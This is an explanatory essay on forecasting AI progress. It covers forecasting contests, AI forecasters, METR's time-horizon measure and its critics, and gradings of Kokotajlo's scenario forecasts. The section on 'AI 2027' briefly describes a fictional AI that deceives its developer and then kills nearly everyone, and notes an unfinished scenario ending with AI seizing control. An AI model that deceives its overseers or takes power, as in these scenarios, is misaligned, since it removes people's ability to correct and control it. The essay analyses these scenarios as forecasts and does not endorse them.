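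One reason for slow adoption, according to Dardaman and Gupta, is that established experts have little incentive to risk their reputations on claims that others can check, while many of the best forecasters are unknown and have no institution behind them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. A probability of 20% is useful to a minister only if someone has already worked out which policy would change at 10% and which at 40%.

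### Why long questions are hard to use

Forecasters improve by finding out where they went wrong, but on long-range questions they find out too late. The next large group of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030, eight years after the entrants made their forecasts.

Waiting years for a prize also weakens the incentive to forecast well. To somebody who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a $100 prize in 2030 was worth about $68 in 2022. Betting markets have the same problem, because gamblers dislike tying up money for years. Organisers can instead pay people for agreeing with other good forecasters, but then people earn just as much when they all make the same mistake.

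The wording of a question can also leave room for dispute about its answer. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code reached 84.3% on MATH. Readers commenting on Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether this counted. The competitions behind MATH forbid calculators, and a program can solve some of the problems by trying a thousand possibilities, but one reader could find no ban on calculators in the text of the Metaculus question. By 2025 the wording hardly mattered, because scores were so near the maximum that MATH could no longer measure progress.

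Broader questions stay relevant longer but are harder to settle. One question in the tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. LEAP settles such questions by a majority of its own panel, which avoids depending on one person but means forecasters must predict what their fellow panellists will think as well as what AI will do. Even the organisers confused the two. A reader found that *Introducing LEAP* had misdescribed the answers to a question of this type, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text.

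Sarma and colleagues consider long-range questions an open problem and recommend frequent contests on milestones six to 24 months away. These would give quicker feedback and show which groups deserve trust on AI in particular. They would also favour subjects that organisers can turn into clearly defined questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) raises this objection to forecasting contests in general, because the problems leaders face are seldom so well defined.

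### AI systems as forecasters

A forecast from a team of human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the answers are good enough, a government could ask thousands of questions instead of a handful.

A team of the best AI systems now does about as well as professional forecasters on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In spring 2025 their lead was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems did much worse than the team of the best ten, so the choice of system matters.

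Other tests have given similar results. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that they probably had.

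The cup's questions spanned four months, however, and AI progress remains hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Some experts told Astral Codex Ten that there may be no special problem, because AI capabilities rise together and the misses since 2022 could all reflect the same bad luck. Others suspect the superforecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. This works well for elections but badly for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time. The second explanation fits better, since forecasters kept underestimating progress after they had seen their earlier misses.

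A good record on short questions is thus evidence of care, calibration and up-to-date knowledge, which help at any range, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do in five years. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on this century's risks, so a government could not have settled on a long-run view by picking the best short-run forecasters. This does not prove that short-run skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody yet knows which of those views is right.

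AI forecasters may eventually let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting years for the outcomes. Developers already give their systems snapshots of old data and ask about events that have since happened, which doesn't work with people who remember the outcomes. In principle, a model trained only on text from before 2015 could make ten-year forecasts that researchers could score immediately. The experiment would fail if the training text contained later information, a problem the FUSE teams also had. For human forecasters, the tournament's 2030 questions will allow the first direct comparison of accuracy at two years and at eight.

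## Extending the trend in how long a task AI can finish

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend did about as well as the median of all the forecasters. Such a rule requires a quantity that has grown steadily and can keep growing. Most benchmarks are unsuitable because their scores can't exceed 100%. METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long the tasks it can finish would take a person, has no such limit.

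The resulting chart helped build support for slowing AI development, including from the US senator Bernie Sanders, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Testers have since applied the measure to cyberattacks, and official scenarios for 2030 also describe AI by the length of the tasks it can finish.

### From a stopwatch to a doubling time

METR first times how long people take to finish tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

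Professionals averaging about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. For each task, METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates for those.

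Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task, and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes does not count. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean a model works for two hours.

The next step is to fit a curve that links a task's length to the model's chance of success. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and can be written as:

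p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the h and β that best match the results. If a task is exactly as long as the time horizon, t/h is 1 and p is 50%, whatever the value of β. These are the predictions for an invented model with h at two hours and β at 0.86:

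| Time a person needs | 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 89% | 80% | 50% | 23% |

This model's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a fourfold gap is two doublings. With a seven-month doubling time, it would take 14 months for models to reach an 80% success rate on tasks they now complete half the time.

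A model with a 50% chance of finishing tasks of a given length may be reliable on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were which could rely on the model for some long jobs and avoid using it for others.

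Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady doubling. In March 2025 it announced a doubling time of about seven months. The revised paper gives 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The time horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

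### Faster than the first trend line

In January 2026 METR revised the measure, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But for models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days with the old tasks to 131 with the new ones, and for models released since 2024 it fell from 109 days to 89.

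The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. This made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers them an improvement. But extending the old and new lines by four years would give results that differ about fivefold, purely because of the choice of tasks.

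On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Extending the first trend line from o3's 110 minutes, with a doubling every seven months, would have given six or seven hours by then, which is below even the bottom of METR's interval. Kwa and colleagues had correctly suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but most people remembered the slower long-run figure.

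The latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months, close to half the original figure. It comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have required less improvement in AI than it seemed to. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute time horizon to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the range from two to 30 minutes between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so a trend fitted to those years makes the underlying improvement look faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that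 time horizons grew exponentially, and their finding cannot explain the rapid growth since then, which was on longer tasks.

The rate also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that time horizons doubled about every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days, for frontier models that had to answer without doing so. Forecasters who extend METR's trend therefore assume that developers will keep finding gains from longer reasoning and better tools as well as from the models themselves.

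### How a threefold disagreement becomes ninetyfold

A time horizon that starts at H₀ and doubles every D months reaches this length after m months:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Starting from one hour, METR's first and latest doubling times give these results:

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 35 hours | 116 hours |
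| 3.6 months | 10 hours | 102 hours | 1,020 hours | 10,300 hours |
| Ratio between them | 3 | 9 | 29 | 89 |

The two forecasters could both have taken their doubling times from METR, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year, and the gap triples each year after that. After four years, one expects AI to complete tasks that take a person about three weeks, and the other expects tasks that take about five years of full-time work.

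Better statistics would not remove the problem. The confidence interval for the original doubling time, 166 to 240 days, looks fairly narrow, but over four years its two ends give time horizons of about 446 and 68 hours, a more than sixfold difference. The interval also covers only sampling error in the past trend, not the possibility that the trend itself would change, as it later did.

An error in the starting point is less serious because it does not compound. If METR's time horizons were all ten times too long, the true values would be 3.3 doublings behind. That would delay every milestone by 23 months at the slower rate and by 12 months at the faster one. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade AI would be doing software tasks that take people days or weeks.

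Officials can also make the disagreement more manageable by asking when AI will reach a given time horizon, instead of how long the horizon will be by a given date. If the time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, doubling every seven months would bring it to a working month in about May 2028, and doubling every 3.6 months would do so in about May 2027. A training ministry can plan for a date that could fall in either 2027 or 2028, but it can do little with a forecast of somewhere between 116 and 10,300 hours.

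### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon at the time, about five hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra allowed for a possible acceleration and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

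On 20 February METR added an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The estimated time horizon, as later corrected, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This was below Cotra's median forecast, but more than ten months of the year remained. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

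Cotra expected the trend to continue without slowing, but allowed too little for an acceleration that was already visible in the data. Applying METR's November doubling time to the same five-hour starting point would have given a forecast of about 46 hours, outside even the original range. An informed forecaster using the right data can therefore be wrong about the year ahead because of the growth rate alone.

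Cotra also questioned whether the measure makes sense for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on the last. But a project that takes one person a year usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them with good records might make progress on projects of almost any size. The time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching improvement in the models. Cotra doubts that this will work fully, since people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. Even so, the 10,300 hours in the table above are not a reliable guide to what such a model could do.

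### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so well on it that the results no longer distinguish them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams that Steinhardt's contest used. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%. Scores can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

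When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. Humanity's Last Exam replaced MMLU in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the record was 44.7%, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A benchmark will therefore often become too easy before forecasters can use it to extend a trend over several years.

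METR's measure has no maximum score, but it works only if models fail some tasks. Once a model solves most of the longest ones, the data no longer put an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval widens. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to something like eight or 20 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

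Choices in the analysis also matter more near the limit. In a March 2026 note, METR said that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. A government that had chosen a 40-hour time horizon as a trigger for new safety rules could not have told from these tasks whether a model had reached it.

Longer tasks would help, but testing people on them is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take a test. In its November update, METR added much longer tasks and relied on estimates of how long they would take people. This extends the scale, but makes it depend on judgement instead of measurement at the lengths that matter most for a forecast beyond a year.

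METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on timing people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI system and human experts would achieve the same improvement. AI is the better value only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real but modest gains of about 1% and 1.5%, though new gains were hard to find because volunteers had already made 82 improvements. METR estimates that human experts spend about $2,500 on each further 1% of speed, but it considers this estimate very uncertain.

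### Unrealistic tasks and few testers

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His reasons are that software has to be able to score every task, a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few, and none involves working with other agents. METR had rated its tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" that are common in real work. No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline.

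Kwa and colleagues had reported the lower scores themselves. They also found that performance on the messier half of the tasks had improved at about the same rate as on the rest, with no sign of a plateau. If that continues, models will be able to finish messy tasks later than tidy ones of the same length, but the doubling time will be the same for both. However, even the messiest METR task is tidier than most jobs, and models could improve at a different rate on work that nobody can score automatically.

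Witkin also points out that about a third of the tasks in METR's largest collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Kwa and colleagues partly addressed this concern in one of METR's checks by giving AI agents a small set of problems from METR's own unpublished code. The agents did about as well as expected, given how long outside contractors needed for the same problems. But the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a two-hour time horizon may correspond to only seven to 24 minutes of work for an employee who knows the project. METR accepts this and compares its testers to new hires or freelancers.

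The human times come from a small group of people. Witkin estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people in its staff's professional networks. In the January 2026 revision, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the times across all 228 tasks are experts' estimates rather than measurements.

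Witkin adds that testers earned $50 to $100 an hour and so had a reason to work slowly. This point is weaker because METR also paid bonuses for success and for finishing fastest. On a task that took testers four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn an extra $100 by taking an hour longer, but would lose a $400 bonus if another tester finished first.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the uncertain human times matter by varying them in several ways, for example by counting failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual time horizons were much less certain, and a consistent bias as large as the normal difference between testers would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which remains untested, the long tasks would look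 shorter than they are, and this would distort the doubling time too.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the reaction to the Mythos result in May because the 16-hour figure applies only to software tasks and only to a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, METR's figure was just over three hours. Marcus also wants results at 95% or 99%. METR says on its methods page that this would require many more very short tasks, and that one flawed task could then distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other, but it has not measured this. Many public services could not use a system that fails one time in five.

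In its November update, METR responded to the complaint about tidy tasks by adding work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than people did. Developers can train a model by trial and error when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is much harder when success takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of rapid change, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

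### Data from the workplace

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well agents do their employees' work. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used these data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's measure give lengths 33 and 41 times greater. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted, so the gap is widening.

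The gap is so large partly because Naam compared the workplace figures with time horizons inferred from a separate index of model ability, not with METR's own measurements. METR's 80% result for Mythos in May was only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, which is within the five- to 18-fold difference METR had found between outsiders and people who knew the code. But Mythos was an older model from another company, so this comparison probably understates the gap.

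The slower growth would be a more serious problem for the forecasts, but the evidence for it is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At a low success rate of about 23%, the length of task they could finish more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

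Both findings can be true if agents are quickly getting better at sometimes completing long jobs while still failing fairly often at short ones. Success also varies with the type of work. Agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. A labour ministry that wants to know which jobs AI will take over should give more weight to the 80% workplace figures. A security agency may care more about the 50% figures, since an attacker can often try again after a failure.

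### Extending the inputs instead

In 2024 Epoch AI projected the inputs to AI models rather than their capabilities. It estimated how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030 under four possible limits. Electricity was the tightest limit, allowing a run about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. The supply of chips allowed a run about 50,000 times larger, and training data about 80,000 times. Delays in moving data between chips would become a barrier only at about a million times. Epoch AI concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was probably feasible if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That increase would be about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

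Each of these estimates has a wide range, but the method suits forecasts several years ahead. Power stations and chip factories take years to plan and build, so analysts can estimate much of the future supply. An energy ministry can use the result directly. But nobody can confidently predict which abilities a given amount of computing power will produce, so a labour ministry can't use the method to find out whether AI will manage month-long projects by 2030.

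It can also miss gains from better methods, and 2026 may be an example. In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any further training. If a model gives the correct piece a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69, and at 60% the loss is 0.51. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last, so the fall should have slowed.

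Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI suggested loss could help people follow the pace of progress. Measuring loss does not require timing people, and it does not run out of hard questions, so it avoids two of the problems with time horizons. But these figures come from one company, cover less than a year of faster progress and measure only how well models predict OpenAI's own code. There is also no established formula for converting a fall in loss into a longer time horizon.

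METR has looked for the cause of a similar acceleration at Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of tests, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it calls that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

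How to extend the trend depends on which explanation is right. If AI is speeding up its own development, the doubling time will probably keep shrinking, and even a forecast that assumes 3.6 months will be too low. If the cause is rising investment, progress should slow when investment stops rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding had changed several times during the work.

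Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's access still depends on company policy. A government that wants to know whether the doubling time will last through the next two years would need the right to see that evidence.

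## Two written forecasts: "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027"

A trend line follows one quantity, but officials also need to know how companies, customers and rival governments might behave as it rises. Daniel Kokotajlo has twice tried to describe all of this together, as a story with dates. "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post from August 2021, covers each year up to 2026. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, continues to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. Both are scenarios, but they contain enough dates and figures for readers to check them as forecasts.

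### Writing one year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021) wrote *What 2026 looks like* by writing the most plausible history of 2022, treating it as having happened, writing 2023 on that basis, and repeating the process. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most authors do, because real events have no ending to aim for.

In "What 2026 Looks Like", the events of each year limit what can happen in the next. The largest models of 2023 take a year to train and use a significant share of Nvidia's chips, so companies stop building bigger models in 2024 and refine the ones they have. In 2025 they make progress by letting models run for longer before they answer. Errors also carry forward from one year to the next. In the post, public interest fades in 2024 because most of the new apps disappointed in 2023, but interest did not actually fade that year.

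This table compares the post's main claims with events up to December 2026.

| Year | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | ChatGPT appeared in November, and a paid version followed in February | Right |
| 2023 | Models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year | GPT-4 cost over $100 million, and OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year | Right |
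| 2024 | Training runs stop growing | Developers put more effort into efficiency, but trained some larger models | Partly right |
| 2024 | Interest fades, and chatbots gain users more slowly | Use kept growing fast | Wrong |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | The main US controls began in October 2022 | Partly right |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Factories opened late, and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
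| 2024 | AI propaganda shapes much of America's political news | No evidence of it on that scale | Wrong |
| 2025 | Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents led progress | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy, which leads to useful agents | Meta's Cicero played well in 2022, but agents came from training on other tasks | Partly right |
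| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | In routine use, above all in programming | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | More than a billion do | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants learn new video games every month and play them with their users | No such mass product | Wrong |
| 2026 | Countries have patchy, often poorly enforced rules on AI propaganda | Rules vary, but the post gives no measure of enforcement | Too vague |
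| 2026 | The internet splits into separate political territories | Rival networks exist, but the largest still mix political camps | Wrong |

Five of these 14 claims are right and three are partly right. The successes are mostly about what AI can do and what people will pay for, while most of the failures concern politics, factories and public opinion.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader's grading, found the same difference between technical and social claims but gave a higher overall score. Of 35 claims for 2022 to 2024, it rated 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share rated right fell from seven of nine in 2022 to seven of 16 in 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after consulting Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

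Graders can also disagree about the same sentence. That reader counted the forecast of no substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, while Collier (2026) treats it as a miss in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Both judgments are possible because "substantially" is open to interpretation.

Kokotajlo told Collier that the propaganda forecast was basically a miss, though the effect is hard to measure because people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. The forecast about games was wrong because processing video is expensive and a chatbot that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra revenue. Models also took longer than expected to play well. According to Planned Obsolescence, an Anthropic model first completed Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps.

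"What 2026 Looks Like" predicted laws against AI persuasion but missed a central American dispute over regulation, which has been whether states may regulate AI at all. The *State of AI Report* (2026) describes a December 2025 presidential order that used lawsuits and funding pressure against state AI laws.

The post also stops just before its most extreme forecast. In a later note, Kokotajlo explained that the unfinished chapter for 2027 ended with AI taking control from humanity. Some readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away had found the published chapters reasonable, and Kokotajlo thinks they didn't realize where the story was heading. The post's good score therefore covers only the chapters that were easier to believe. Kokotajlo also failed to foresee AI proving famous theorems in 2026, but no grading of the post counts this omission against it.

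Even so, few people in 2021 expected anything close to what happened. Kokotajlo challenged critics to find an equally detailed story from that year that proved more accurate. The challenge is fair, and such a story would also provide the baseline that Muehlhauser found missing from old forecasts.

### From coding agents to automated research

After writing the post, Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024. He wrote *AI 2027* with the blogger Scott Alexander, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and Lifland, who had an outstanding record on the forecasting platform INFER. Their group is called the AI Futures Project. They again wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They set out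 their assumptions about computing power, dates, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security in separate papers.

"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In mid-2025, AI companies sell personal assistants that often make mistakes and coding agents that sometimes save programmers hours or days. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that helps with AI research. By March 2027 it has a "superhuman coder", which does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. Experiments then take less human labour, so OpenBrain develops better systems sooner. One of these systems can also replace the researchers, and its successors reach superintelligence around the end of 2027.

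"AI 2027" has two endings. In the first, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival despite signs that its own AI is deceiving it, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the second, more hopeful ending, which was written afterwards, the company slows down and regains control of its systems, but power becomes concentrated among the few people who direct them.

The year in the title "AI 2027" was always tentative. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", because Kokotajlo's median date had moved a year later during the writing. Alexander also wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in 2021, then listed the errors on chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda.

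### Behind schedule, then ahead of it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had co-written the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
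|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors got 65% by averaging the results by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that most of the measures are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. Progress on the measure that matters most to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One author replied that revenue, a practical test, had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate of the overall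 pace to about 75%.

The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025. They corrected their model, and a randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early that year. In December a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. Then the dates moved earlier again, starting with AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These were Kokotajlo's medians:

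| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than automated coding. The AI Futures Project defines the researcher milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

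The last change followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the study's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and their medians reportedly fell between May and November. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that could do all white-collar work arriving before 2028. In January, Lifland's median for a similar milestone had been 2035.

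Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors' full model gave February 2027, but only after they kept just the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of that model had put the chance of such a speed-up at under 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of simulations and depends on METR's uncertain estimate being right. The authors call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

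Others were more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were reacting late to evidence the companies had already published. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued that the workplace data from OpenAI and Google also fall far below the scenario's original curve. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that METR's redacted report "is missing too much".

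Good forecasters revise their forecasts when they get new evidence. But a government that had planned around Lifland's August forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in about 2030 would have lost three years of preparation time by November. Many laws take longer than those three months to pass.

### The dispute over the timeline model

The original dates came partly from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which the start-up FutureSearch helped write. One of its methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal criticized this model in detail.

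The main objection concerned the shape of the curve. METR's trend has a constant doubling time, but the model gave substantial weight to a faster curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, infinitely many doublings take:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it was at the start. An AI system that starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes would reach one working month after about 31 months. A system that starts at 15 seconds would get there only about nine months later. With a constant five-month doubling time, the weaker system would need an extra 30 months. The forecast therefore depends too little on data about current ability and too much on the assumed shape of the curve, for which titotal saw little evidence.

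Another objection, which the authors later confirmed, was that a graph they had shared did not show what their model predicted. The error affects their own grading, because METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph.

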